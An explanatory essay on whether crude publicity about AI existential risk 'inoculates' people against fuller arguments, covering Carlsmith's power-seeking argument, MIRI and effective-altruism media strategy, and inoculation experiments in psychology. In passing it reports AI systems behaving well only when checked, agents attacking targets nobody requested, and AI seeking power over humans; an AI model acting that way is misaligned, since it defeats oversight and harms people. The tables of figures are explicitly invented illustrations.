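# Does publicity about AI risk make people harder to persuade by the full arguments?

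## What the claim says and how it could be true

AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future. Many people first hear of it through publicity: news, films, books, open letters, social media and celebrity statements that reach people who did not seek out the subject. Some people who take the risk seriously fear that crude publicity makes its audience harder to persuade with better arguments later. They call this "idea inoculation". The term comes from psychology, where inoculation means building people's resistance to a persuasive message by first showing them a weakened form of it, usually with a refutation.

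Suppose a woman knows about AI risk only from a CBS News headline, *Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking Warn Killer Robots Could Destroy Humanity*. Some years later, a friend hands her a long, careful paper on why advanced AI might be dangerous. The claim is that she would have been more open to the paper if she had never seen the headline. That could be true in several ways, and in some of them she still ends up more worried about AI than she would have been without the headline.

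*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) is a full argument, meaning a reasoned case for AI existential risk with its premises and replies to objections. It has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it: (1) by 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy and persuasion, and that make plans based on a fairly accurate understanding of what they would gain from power over people; (2) developers have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems; (3) it is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems seek power in these ways and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage; (5) this scales up until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost its power; and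 (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe. The argument rests on the idea that power helps with almost any objective, so a capable planner with the wrong objective has a reason to acquire it, even without a robot body or any hatred of people.

People who accept this chain differ widely on how likely it is. Carlsmith put the probability of the whole chain at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% a year later. *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, argues along similar lines that AI progress will not stop at human level, that very capable systems will pursue goals tenaciously, and that current methods cannot reliably give them the right ones. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon. Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025) makes a different kind of full argument, in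 which the main danger is the power that artificial superintelligence would confer, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not any machine slips out of control. Nielsen thinks many people find the rogue-machine story implausible and so mistakenly dismiss existential risk altogether. If he is right, the friend's choice of paper matters a good deal.

Very little of this appears in the publicity. *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, an opinion piece in Freethink, recalls a June 2023 TIME cover that announced the end of humanity, and a headline about evil superhuman robots rising up like the Terminator. The Terminator films are also publicity. Reynolds (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, says that for almost forty years they have influenced how people picture AI gone wrong. The Center for AI Safety published a more sober one-sentence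 statement in 2023, which called for the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives a conclusion and a list of eminent signatories, but no premises.

The same piece of writing can supply both the publicity and the full argument. When Stephen Hawking and three other scientists published a newspaper column about AI, the website io9 reported it under a headline about our "worst mistake in history". Miles Klee, in the Daily Dot, pointed out that the column itself was measured and that much depended on the word "could". Popular books work similarly. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, contains a full argument, but many people will see its title and never open it.

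### Four outcomes

When someone says that publicity "inoculates" people, they could mean any of four things.

They could mean backfire, where a message moves people away from the conclusion it argues for. The woman reads the killer-robot headline, finds it silly, and becomes less worried about AI. The friend's paper can also backfire, if she finishes it less convinced than when she started.

The claim could mean attenuation, where the full argument changes people's views less if they have already seen publicity about AI risk. People who saw the publicity could still end up as convinced as people who hadn't, or more so.

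A net loss means that people who saw publicity and then the full argument end up less persuaded than people who saw only the full argument. If the aim is to persuade people who read the full argument, this is the outcome that would make the publicity a mistake.

The claim could also mean avoidance, in which people who saw publicity become less willing to read or hear the full argument. The woman thanks her friend and puts the paper in a drawer, though it might have persuaded her as much as anyone if she had read it.

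### The two-by-two comparison

To tell these apart, it helps to imagine four groups of people, alike in every other way. One group sees neither publicity nor the full argument, one sees only the argument, one sees only publicity, and one sees publicity and then the argument. Afterwards everyone rates their concern about AI existential risk from 0 to 100. Here are some invented averages:

| | No full argument | Full argument | Effect of the argument |
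|---|---|---|---|
| No publicity | 20 | 35 | 15 |
| Publicity | 26 | 37 | 11 |

The argument adds 15 points for people who saw no publicity and 11 for people who did. Attenuation is the difference between those two differences:

(35 − 20) − (37 − 26) = 4

The argument raised concern by 4 points less among people who had already seen the publicity. But the publicity had raised their concern by 6 points, so they finished at 37, which is 2 points above the people who saw only the argument. Someone who looked only at the right-hand column would see the 4-point attenuation without the earlier gain, and might conclude that the publicity had done damage.

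If the 37 were 31 instead, the argument would add only 5 points after publicity, and attenuation would grow to 10. People who saw both would finish 4 points below people who saw only the argument, which is a net loss.

In both examples, the net loss equals attenuation minus whatever the publicity added by itself. That is 4 − 6 = −2 in the original table, a net gain, and 10 − 6 = 4 in the altered one. Publicity that persuades people a little can therefore cause some attenuation without doing harm on balance. If the publicity backfires, however, there is a net loss even without attenuation. For example, if the headline alone had lowered concern from 20 to 14, and the argument had then added its full 15 points, readers would have finished at 29 instead of 35, a net loss of 6.

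Attenuation can also occur without anyone becoming resistant to the argument. One such case is saturation, where the full argument adds little because its audience has already absorbed its content. For example, if the publicity was a good newspaper feature that explained two of Carlsmith's six premises, its readers would come to the paper already moved by those two, and the paper could move them only by the other four.

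Overlap of this sort can explain only a limited amount of attenuation, though. In the table, publicity alone added 6 points. If the argument repeated everything that produced those 6 points, people who saw both would finish at 35, the same as people who saw only the argument, and attenuation would be 6. Overlap cannot push them any lower, as long as hearing a point twice does not make it less convincing. Saturation could therefore explain all 4 points of attenuation in the original table, but at most 6 of the 10 in the altered table. Something else has to account for the remaining 4, which equal the net loss. This makes net loss much better evidence of resistance than attenuation is.

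### What evidence each outcome takes

Backfire from publicity is the easiest to test. Researchers randomly assign people to see either publicity or something unrelated, then compare their views. Testing for net loss also takes only two groups. Both read the full argument, but one sees publicity first. Testing for attenuation takes all four groups and many more people, because the estimate combines the uncertainty in four averages. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment needs roughly 1,225 people per group, or 4,900 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting attenuation of 4 points at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the argument's own 15-point effect would take fewer than 50 people per group. A study can therefore be large enough to show that an argument persuades people but far too small to show whether publicity weakened its effect.

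To measure avoidance, researchers have to offer people the argument, leave them free to ignore it, and count who opens it and who finishes it. An experiment that pays everyone to read the argument can't measure this. Average concern is a poor measure of avoidance because it can hide a large drop in readership. Suppose that 10 people in 100 would normally read the paper and that publicity cuts this to 5. If every reader still moves by 15 points, losing half the readers changes the average across all 100 people by less than one point. Publicity might instead lead more people to look for the paper, so the number of readers could rise or fall.

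Almost everyone has already seen some publicity about AI risk, which complicates all of these designs. After four decades of Terminator films, "no publicity" in an experiment means no extra publicity during the experiment. Such a study measures the effect of one more headline on people who have already seen many, and it may miss damage done by the earlier ones.

Surveys taken before and after an event are much cheaper, but they can seem to answer the question when they don't. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard. Soares spoke for 13 minutes on the case in his book, Kestin put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience then asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the same survey before and after. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction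 or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It rose by 12 points among people who had previously heard a little about the arguments and by 3 among those who had heard a great deal, but fell by 4 among the ten self-described experts.

This looks like attenuation, since the more people had heard before, the less the event moved them. But Kestin and Soares asked how much people had heard or read about *arguments* for the risk, so "a great deal" could mean years of headlines or a close reading of Carlsmith. Earlier exposure was not randomly assigned, and people who follow a subject closely differ from newcomers in many other ways. No group took the survey twice without hearing the talk, so some of the rise may come from social pressure to agree with the speaker, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge. Saturation is hard to confirm or rule out. The familiar attendees did not start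 with higher estimates than the newcomers, which counts against the simplest version, but people who have already thought an argument through have little reason to change their minds again, wherever they settled. The fall among experts came from two people. Avoidance could not have shown up, since everyone in the room had chosen to come.

Opinion trends are even weaker evidence. If concern rises after a year of heavy coverage, the coverage may have caused it, or people may have tried the new AI products and drawn their own conclusions. If concern stays flat, the public may have grown resistant, already absorbed the message, or not been paying attention. Polls average the views of people whose exposure to the coverage varies in unknown ways. Most of them have never read a full argument, and polls don't show how they would respond to one.

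### Mistake or judgement

"Resistance" is a neutral word here. Someone who remains unmoved by a full argument may have made the kind of mistake Nielsen describes, dismissing the whole subject because one story about it is implausible, or she may have judged the argument well. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus 2025), a review of the Yudkowsky and Soares book, finds the book's case vivid but unproven. According to the review, the book does not settle how hard it is to give AI systems the right goals, whether a system with the wrong goals could defeat humanity, or what people will do in the years before such a system exists. A reader with those doubts has grounds for resisting, and she could have them whether or not she had ever seen a killer-robot headline.

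A long argument can also lower people's concern without their rejecting it, because the probabilities of its premises multiply. Someone who gives each of Carlsmith's six premises a 60% chance, given the ones before it, arrives at a total of just under 5%. At 80% for each, the total is about 26%. Both readers think every step is more likely than not. Someone who concluded from the TIME cover that extinction was probable, then read Carlsmith and agreed with everything he wrote, would have to become less worried. A study that measured only concern would count this as backfire.

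Several processes could cause real resistance. Publicity sometimes includes a rebuttal, as when a news story quotes a scientist who ridicules the idea, and the reader then has an answer ready for the next time. This is the closest case to what psychologists call inoculation. A poor version of the argument might also do harm without a rebuttal, if people infer that no better version exists or come to think of the subject as science fiction. Warnings can antagonise people whose politics or livelihood they seem to threaten, so the same message can divide an audience. And people may tire of alarms when no disaster follows. These processes should have different effects that can be observed. Tiredness should appear mainly as avoidance, before the woman has read a page of her friend's paper, whereas a remembered rebuttal can affect her response only once she has started reading.

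## How the worry arose and how it shaped outreach about AI risk

The worry spread from two blog posts of April 2014, neither about AI. *Measles and the Inoculation Effect* (2014), on the blog Gruntled and Hinged, described inoculation, in which people who have refuted a weak argument resist stronger ones later, as almost a reason never to argue for a good cause. Parents can use the same effect to prepare their children. A child who has already worked out why "everybody's doing it" is a bad reason to smoke has an answer ready when a teenager offers her a cigarette.

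A cause with clumsy supporters may suffer from the same effect. In the post's example, A doubts global warming, and B tries to change his mind by pointing out how hot last summer was. A replies that this winter was one of the coldest on record. When C later presents climate data and the scientific consensus, A won't listen. This doesn't show that B did any harm, because A was already a sceptic and might have dismissed C anyway. To find out, we would need to compare A with a similar sceptic who heard from C first.

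Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, took up the idea the same month in *The Cowpox of Doubt* (2014). He complained that debunking easy targets for fun, such as homeopathy and moon-landing hoaxes, teaches an audience that false beliefs are always obvious and that only other people hold them. To explain inoculation, he imagined someone telling a Christian that Jesus was just a copy of the god Mithras. The Christian looks this up, finds it isn't true, and decides that atheists believe stupid things.

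This process differs from the one in the smoking example. The facts about Mithras won't help the Christian answer a better argument for atheism, but he is left with a low opinion of the people who make such arguments. In the same way, someone who laughed at a killer-robot headline might distrust Carlsmith's paper because she associates it with the people behind such headlines. Alexander offered this as a worry and did not test it. He also didn't expect reading about lizard people to affect anyone's judgement in a dispassionate debate, such as one between rival theories of the universe.

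Conor Moreton brought the phrase "idea inoculation" to LessWrong, a forum whose members have long discussed AI risk. The post no longer exists, but the comments on it survive. Moreton combined inoculation with "inferential distance", the amount of background a listener still needs to understand an idea. According to one reader's summary, a quick or clumsy explanation of a complex idea leaves the listener with a distorted version, which she later mistakes for the real idea and dismisses when she meets it again. If that is right, Carlsmith's argument should be especially vulnerable, since a newcomer has to follow several unfamiliar steps before it stops sounding like the plot of a film.

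One other commenter thought that students who have met a small version of an idea lose interest because they believe they've already "got it". Such students would avoid the idea without being hostile to it. Another brought up the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to favour things they meet repeatedly, and admitted that it may not be obvious how a particular listener will react. The liveliest disagreement was about whether people who grew up in the same town share more background than people who have studied the same technical subjects. Nobody in the surviving comments asked for evidence that the effect occurs. An experiment to test it on AI risk was proposed in 2021.

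### The fidelity model

By then a similar idea had already become policy in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them give AI existential risk a high priority. In *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, Vaughan (2017) explained why the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement, had become sceptical of mass media.

The model starts from the children's game of telephone. Players whisper a message down a line, and it comes out garbled. If they passed written notes instead, more of it would survive. Fidelity is how accurately a method of communication preserves an idea. Effective altruism consists of many connected ideas with a lot of qualifications, so it needs high-fidelity methods. Mass media rarely have room for that much detail.

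Vaughan's main example was "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. A philosopher can spend fifteen pages on who would otherwise have taken the job and what skills the donor gives up by taking it, but journalists told young people in headlines to join Wall Street and save the world. Distorted versions can also outcompete accurate ones, because they attract more attention and are easier to remember.

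Vaughan proposed judging any channel by how many ideas it can carry, how much nuance it can add to each, whether the setting makes people willing to change their minds, and whether the speaker gets enough feedback to correct misunderstandings. A long private conversation does well by these criteria, while a heated political argument on Twitter does badly on all four.

This shows that mass media distort ideas, but not that the distortion does lasting harm. A reader of the Wall Street headline could forget it, or discard it when she came across the philosophy paper. To argue that the harm lasts, Vaughan used a second model, by Owen Cotton-Barratt, which describes people by how much they know about a set of ideas (awareness) and how favourably they feel towards them (inclination). Under some assumptions, raising awareness without raising inclination wins a few supporters quickly but reduces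 the number who could ever be won. Vaughan suggested that the Wall Street articles may have done this, and pointed to the criticism that one of them attracted.

This second step, which introduces idea inoculation, is the weakest part of the case. It assumes that many people would like the ideas if they understood them. But some critics of earning to give may have understood it and disliked it, in which case a better article would not have changed their minds.

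The Centre for Effective Altruism had once treated mass media as a key way to spread its ideas, but it moved towards books, podcasts, conferences, local groups and academic work. Its *Models of Community Building* gives two further reasons for choosing an audience carefully. It is harder to make people like an idea than to make them aware of it, so the Centre preferred to inform people who were already sympathetic. It also believed that some individuals could have many orders of magnitude more impact than others. If so, putting off one such person could outweigh a great deal of successful publicity.

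Vaughan later added that misunderstanding some ideas does much less harm than misunderstanding others. Encouraging people to give effectively seemed fairly safe, partly because it was close to ideas they already had. Messages about AI existential risk are less safe by that standard, because the closest idea many people already have is the Terminator.

### Criticism from inside the movement

In *Revisiting EA's media policy*, Arepo (2022) objected that the Centre had offered only general anecdotes for its policy and that, as far as Arepo knew, five years had passed without further public discussion of it. Arepo also argued that many people doing roughly what you want may be worth more than a few doing almost exactly what you want. For example, Peter Singer's philosophical argument for animal welfare grew into an animal rights movement with a somewhat different philosophy, and some people responded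 to the case for veganism by only eating less meat. Under the fidelity model, the first is a mutation and the second a dilution, but Arepo thought both had been very good for animals.

Arepo also pointed out that refusing to talk to journalists doesn't stop them writing. When a reporter from The Economist wanted to write about a hotel for effective altruists in Blackpool, Arepo invited him to visit, but the organisers later took a friend's advice and asked him not to come. He came anyway, and they turned him away at the door. His article ended with a local hotelier complaining about the noise. Arepo suspected that if they had been friendlier, the reporter would have looked properly at what the residents were doing. More generally, if supporters stay quiet, detractors will supply more of the coverage. Other critics accepted the fidelity model but similarly argued that staying silent on social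 media leaves distorted versions of an idea unopposed.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, defended the caution in a reply to Arepo. He said almost everyone he knew who had given interviews on subjects close to the community had regretted it, because journalists twisted their words and they had no way to correct the result. Several others replied that their own interviews had gone well. One commenter suggested, half in jest, that people should toss a coin to decide whether to accept each interview request and then compare the articles. That experiment would have measured how accurate the coverage was, but not how readers responded to a better argument afterwards.

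These disputes were mostly about effective altruism as a whole. In early 2023, Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the foundation Open Philanthropy, gave advice specifically about AI. He wanted people to talk about the risks, but thought two kinds of message could do harm if spread on their own.

Karnofsky described a person who tries to persuade a friend first that powerful AI is enormously important and may arrive soon, and then that building it too hastily is dangerous. The first point is easier to grasp, so the friend accepts only that one, concludes that his own country had better build powerful AI before anyone else does, and goes off to help. Karnofsky had seen this happen several times, though he gave no examples, and he was especially worried about people in national security. The friend found the message persuasive, so this isn't resistance in any of the usual senses. If a survey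 asked him how important AI was, his answer would make the conversation look like a success.

The second message is that AI is dangerous, with little explanation of how. Since "dangerous" suggests "powerful", it can have the same effect as the first message. It can also leave people with the wrong idea of what to watch for. Karnofsky feared that AI systems might learn to behave well only when people were checking. Someone who expects obvious misbehaviour would then see fewer incidents and conclude that engineers had solved the problem. He advised explaining enough for people to hold their own in a detailed argument, and admitted that this is much harder than getting them to agree that AI safety matters.

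### The turn to mass publicity

Musk, Hawking and the writers of several popular books had sought publicity for AI existential risk for years before 2023, but one outreach group estimated that a typical news outlet still ran only a few articles a year on the subject, compared with dozens or hundreds on climate change. The same group thought the danger of making people harder to persuade later was overstated, because a poor first article would convince so few people that it could hardly do irreversible damage.

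In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a pause on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. The signatories, who included hundreds of prominent researchers and entrepreneurs, wanted time to study the risks. Wired covered the letter under the headline *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* (2023). The article's first paragraph described the proposal correctly, but people who read only the headline were told that the pause applied to ChatGPT, which was already in public use. The statement on extinction, published two months later, was only one sentence long, which left less for a headline to distort.

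MIRI, which had mainly done technical research, also turned to the public in 2023, with a TED talk, podcast appearances and a TIME article that called for shutting down AI development. Harlan Stewart, who works on MIRI's communications, said it made the change because it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve the alignment problem (how to give AI systems the right goals) in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments could agree to halt frontier AI development.

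In the communications strategy it published in May 2024, MIRI rejected the usual advice to be diplomatic. It argued that many other organisations were already making a milder case in public, even though many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI. It also argued that audiences were tired of political language and could tell when someone was manipulating them, and that only the full message would motivate a request as drastic as a worldwide halt. MIRI accepted that some people would discount its message or stop inviting it in the short term. It said it needed to reach the general public as well as officials, because elected politicians want to please their constituents.

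Vaughan, too, had worried about ideas becoming diluted as they spread. MIRI also wanted to keep its message intact, but did not conclude that it should avoid mass media. Its plan divides content into "wave" content, which is short-lived, such as a television interview or a social media post, and "rock" content, which lasts for years, such as a book or a website. Someone might hear about the risk on a talk show, become curious, look MIRI up, read the longer case, and then follow MIRI on social media. MIRI planned a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference for the complications the book would have to leave out. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* followed in 2025.

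The plan works only if wave content makes people more likely to seek out the rock, so it fails if publicity makes them avoid it. MIRI hoped that mapping the cycle would show where it was losing people, but said it was hard to measure how effective its various channels were.

MIRI's staff disagreed about how audiences think. Howe wrote in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that senior people knew the many ways clever readers go wrong with MIRI's arguments, while newer writers had experience teaching difficult concepts to more ordinary audiences. Each group doubted that the other's approach would work. By spring 2024, the communications manager thought this disagreement was a major obstacle to publishing anything. The team tried some rapid message testing and held long conversations with people who knew varying amounts about AI, which produced some hypotheses that still needed testing. For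 2025 it decided to say things in time even when it wasn't fully satisfied with the wording, which is close to the opposite of what the fidelity model advises.

Later that year, the Future of Life Institute gathered signatures for a letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence. More than 50,000 people had signed it when the Center for AI Safety's newsletter covered it.

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published their own appeal, a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison counted 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. They wanted it to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open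 Letter*, thought that whatever readers made of the request, the letter showed that many people inside the companies expected AI research to speed up soon and were terrified of what might follow.

In January 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had criticised the "doomerism" that peaked in 2023 and 2024 for often using exaggerated language that sounded like religion or science fiction. He said public discussion had then swung towards AI's opportunities and away from its risks, although the real danger was closer. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the industry to slow down because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He added that slowing down would give the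 public more time to deliberate.

He still thought the 2023 proposals to pause had made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. On this view, someone who rejected a pause in 2023 for that reason had judged well but would need to reconsider in 2026. His follow-up in November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation to limit the speed of AI development but maintained that a complete stop was neither feasible nor desirable.

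Some readers distrusted these appeals even though they came with a full explanation. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described reactions ranging from "marketing ploy" to the complaint that slowing down was nowhere near enough. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition made the risks worse, but noted that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He didn't think the industry should regulate itself. Explaining Amodei's argument accurately would do little to answer that objection, because it is about who is making the argument.

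By this time, staying quiet could no longer keep AI risk out of the news. Howe recalled that in 2023 the media had wanted more interviews than MIRI could provide. Alberto thought safety concerns had gone mainstream by September 2026, after a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic. If most people will hear about AI risk anyway, supporters of publicity have another reason to make sure some of what people hear is accurate.

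### How both sides can be right

The people who avoided mass media and the people who sought it were often thinking of different audiences. Suppose, purely for illustration, that publicity persuades 3% of those who see it but halves the full argument's success rate, from 30% to 15%, among those who later encounter it. A million general readers see the publicity, and 2% of them later encounter the full argument. The publicity also reaches 500 specialists, such as AI researchers, some of whom reacted to early publicity with irritation. Of the 500, 60% later encounter the argument. Assume for simplicity that everyone persuaded by publicity stays persuaded, and that the full argument persuades different people.

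| | General readers | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| See the publicity | 1,000,000 | 500 |
| Later meet the full argument | 20,000 | 300 |
| Gained through publicity (3% of those who see it) | 30,000 | 15 |
| Argument persuades without earlier publicity (30%) | 6,000 | 90 |
| Argument persuades after publicity (15%) | 3,000 | 45 |
| Lost through the weaker effect of the argument | 3,000 | 45 |
| Overall change | +27,000 | −30 |

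The publicity affects individuals in both groups the same way, but it gains 27,000 people in one group and loses 30 in the other because a larger share of the second group goes on to hear the full argument. With these percentages, publicity does harm when more than 20% of its audience would go on to hear the full argument, because 3% divided by 15% is 20%.

Whether the campaign is worthwhile overall depends on how much the specialists matter, because it gains 900 general readers for every specialist it loses. The Centre for Effective Altruism believes that some people may have many orders of magnitude more impact than others, and someone who shares that belief could reasonably reject the campaign. MIRI could reasonably accept it, because MIRI wanted voters to put pressure on politicians and neither expected to convince a supermajority of recognised AI experts nor thought it had to.

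Publicity may also change how many people encounter the argument. If it led 4% of general readers to the argument instead of 2%, 40,000 would encounter it and 15% of them, or 6,000, would find it persuasive. That would make up the loss of 3,000, since the argument would also have persuaded 6,000 without publicity. MIRI's wave content is supposed to bring more people to the argument in this way. But if publicity put specialists off, and only 40% of them encountered the argument instead of 60%, the argument would persuade 30 of them. Publicity itself would persuade another 15, for a total of 45, half of the 90 whom the argument would have persuaded alone.

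These figures assume that specialists hear nothing about AI risk if supporters stay silent, but they may hear about it anyway. Suppose that without the supporters' publicity, the 500 specialists will see hostile coverage that persuades nobody and halves the argument's success rate. The argument then persuades 45 of them. If the supporters' own publicity replaces the hostile coverage, the total is 60, so publicity gains 15 specialists instead of losing 30. If the coverage they would have seen anyway is just as good as the supporters' own, replacing it gains nothing. That people will hear about AI risk anyway is therefore a reason for publicity only when the supporters' version is better than the one it replaces.

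## Prior exposure to an argument together with its refutation

In the last example, hostile coverage halved the full argument's success rate, but that figure was imaginary. Since 1961, psychologists have measured a similar effect by testing how much less a strong argument persuades people who have already read a weaker version of it along with a rebuttal.

The psychologist William McGuire studied how people could become harder to persuade. He thought that beliefs nobody has ever challenged are vulnerable, because the people who hold them have no practice in defending them and see no need to. He compared these people to someone raised in a germ-free environment, who looks healthy but has no defence against a virus.

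Inoculation is supposed to fix both problems. A message first mentions some arguments against the reader's belief, so she realises that it could be attacked. Compton (2018), in *Inoculation and/as doubt*, calls this realisation "threat" and describes it as the source of people's motivation to resist. The arguments are weak or only briefly stated, so they shouldn't change her mind. The message then refutes them, which gives her material for a defence against stronger attacks later.

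### The first experiment and its replication

McGuire and Papageorgis (1961) tested this on college students. They chose health beliefs that almost all the students held and had never heard anyone dispute, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. *Resistance to Persuasion* (Vinson, 1978), a thesis that reviews McGuire's experiments, reports that more than 75% of students gave these beliefs the top rating on a 15-point scale. For some beliefs, students worked through arguments against the belief and refutations of those arguments (a refutational defence). For others, they worked through arguments for the belief (a supportive defence). Two days later, they read attacks on the beliefs and rated how true they thought each belief was.

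Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, repeated the experiment with 679 Dutch students and two beliefs: that antibiotics have been of great importance to mankind, and that it is important to invest in education. Their attack came between two and seven days after the defence. These are the average ratings from both experiments:

| | 1961 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, before any attack | 12.62 | 13.13 |
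| Attack without a defence | 6.64 | 10.91 |
| Attack after a supportive defence | 7.39 | 10.97 |
| Attack after a refutational defence | about 10 | 11.51 |

In the 1961 experiment, the refutational defence prevented more than half of the damage that the attack would otherwise have done to students' beliefs, while the supportive defence prevented very little. Yet the supportive defence had looked better before the attack, when students who had read only supporting arguments rated their beliefs at 14.34, well above the ratings of students who had read nothing. McGuire called this the "paper tiger" effect. Someone's confidence before hearing a strong argument is therefore a poor guide to how they will respond to it, which is another reason not to rely on opinion polls to detect resistance.

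The attack in the Dutch study corresponds to the full argument in the first section's two-by-two comparison, and the refutational message corresponds to the publicity. The attack moved undefended students by 2.22 points and inoculated students by 1.40, so attenuation was 0.82. The refutational message had itself moved students 0.22 points towards the attack's conclusion (from 13.13 to 12.91), though a difference that small could easily be chance. Subtracting 0.22 from 0.82 leaves a net loss of 0.60, which is how much further inoculated students were from the attack's conclusion than undefended students after both groups had received the attack (11.51 against 10.91).

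The true loss may be smaller, because Fransen and colleagues first measured belief after the defence and dropped 188 students who scored below 10 on either belief. Any students whom the counterarguments persuaded straight away, despite the refutations, were the most likely to be dropped. The protection was clear for education, but for antibiotics the inoculated students resisted persuasion only slightly better than undefended ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

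Banas and Rains (2010) is a meta-analysis of many inoculation experiments. After an attack on their beliefs, inoculated people were more resistant to persuasion than untreated people by roughly 0.4 standard deviations, and more resistant than people who had read supporting arguments by roughly 0.2. The Dutch replication found about 0.4 and 0.5 for the same two comparisons. The meta-analysis doesn't include McGuire's own experiments because he didn't report enough statistics, and only about half of the experiments in it included a supportive defence.

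An effect of 0.4 standard deviations would be serious for anyone trying to persuade people about AI. In the first section's example, where ratings of concern had a standard deviation of 25 points, it would be 10 points, two-thirds of what the full argument added. But in these experiments, people already held the belief being attacked, received a long, explicit refutation of the arguments against it, and usually faced the attack within days.

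### Old arguments and new ones

Suppose the killer-robot article had quoted an engineer who explained that robots have no feelings and so can't hate us. The woman would then have an answer to the article, but Carlsmith's case for AI existential risk, in the paper her friend gives her, doesn't require machines to hate anyone. The engineer's rebuttal would make her more resistant to that case only if inoculation against one argument also protects people against another.

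McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, tested this with 168 students, each of whom read all the material in one session. For example, on the belief that everyone should see a doctor once a year, some students read a refutation of the argument that annual check-ups would swamp medical facilities. They then read an attack on the belief that used either that same argument or a new one, such as that check-ups encourage hypochondria.

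Across four beliefs, students' average rating was 12.44 without an attack and 9.94 after an attack with no defence. Among students who had first read a refutation of the arguments used in the attack, the average was 12.16. When students had read the refutation but the attack used new arguments, the average was 9.96, so the refutation had not helped. Students who had read both the refutation and some supporting arguments averaged about 11.25 after an attack that used new arguments.

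That result suggests the engineer's rebuttal wouldn't make the woman more resistant to Carlsmith's paper unless the article also gave her positive reasons to think AI was safe. But other experiments had different results. In one that Vinson describes, a week passed between the defence and the attack. Belief fell to 5.73 among students who read only the attack, but stayed at 8.70 among those who had first read refutations of different arguments. McGuire thought the delay had given them time to think of their own defences. These students also rated the attack as less credible, even though they hadn't read refutations of its arguments. In the meta-analysis, which pools the experiments, refuting different arguments protects people about as well as refuting the same ones.

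So a rebuttal of the Terminator story could plausibly make people somewhat more resistant to Carlsmith's argument. It is unclear how different the second argument can be before this resistance disappears. In McGuire's experiments, both arguments attacked the same simple statement about health. A person who has rejected "robots will rise up and kill us" may not see "AI developers could permanently lose control of their systems" as an attack on the same belief.

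McGuire also had some students read the attack first and the refutation afterwards, which made almost no difference. Students who read a refutation of the attack's own arguments ended at 12.31 if it came second and 12.16 if it came first. If this result holds for AI, first impressions matter less than people who worry about idea inoculation tend to assume. A supporter who makes sure that people meet the full argument before the rebuttal may gain little, because the rebuttal hurts the argument in either order. This is only one experiment, though, and everything in it happened within two hours.

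The protection fades over longer periods. In the meta-analysis, resistance was similar whether the attack came immediately or after a moderate delay, but weaker after two weeks. Sander van der Linden, a Cambridge psychologist who worked with Google on inoculation videos, found the same fading outside the laboratory. In an article for CREST, a British research centre on security threats, he describes a YouTube campaign with about 5 million views. Its 90-second videos taught viewers to recognise manipulative techniques such as false dichotomies. Viewers quizzed within a day of watching were 5–10% better at spotting misleading content, but the effect wore off over time.

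Reminders may help, but the results are mixed. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarises experiments that followed people for 30 days. A booster that refreshed people's memory of an inoculation video preserved its full original effect. Boosters for a written inoculation and for a game had no statistically significant benefit.

So a single article is a poor explanation for resistance years later. If the woman read the engineer's rebuttal in 2015 and never thought about it again, it probably has little effect on how she reads Carlsmith now. But if AI comes up at lunch every few weeks and a colleague says "that's just science fiction" each time, she gets regular boosters.

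### Climate change and genetically modified food

Students have no reason to feel strongly about brushing their teeth, but technology risk is more political, and people already have opinions about it. Several research teams have tested whether inoculation can protect accurate beliefs about climate change, also a political topic, from misinformation.

Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) warned people about "fake experts", who speak on subjects outside their expertise. The warning reduced the influence of a misleading article about climate science among people who strongly supported free markets, the group one would expect to be most receptive to it. Van der Linden and colleagues (2017) also reported positive results on climate change. When Schmid-Petri and Bürger (2022) repeated Cook's experiment in Germany, they found only a small effect on climate beliefs, among some supporters of free markets.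 They suggested that opinion is less polarised there, so many participants already held accurate beliefs and had little room to improve.

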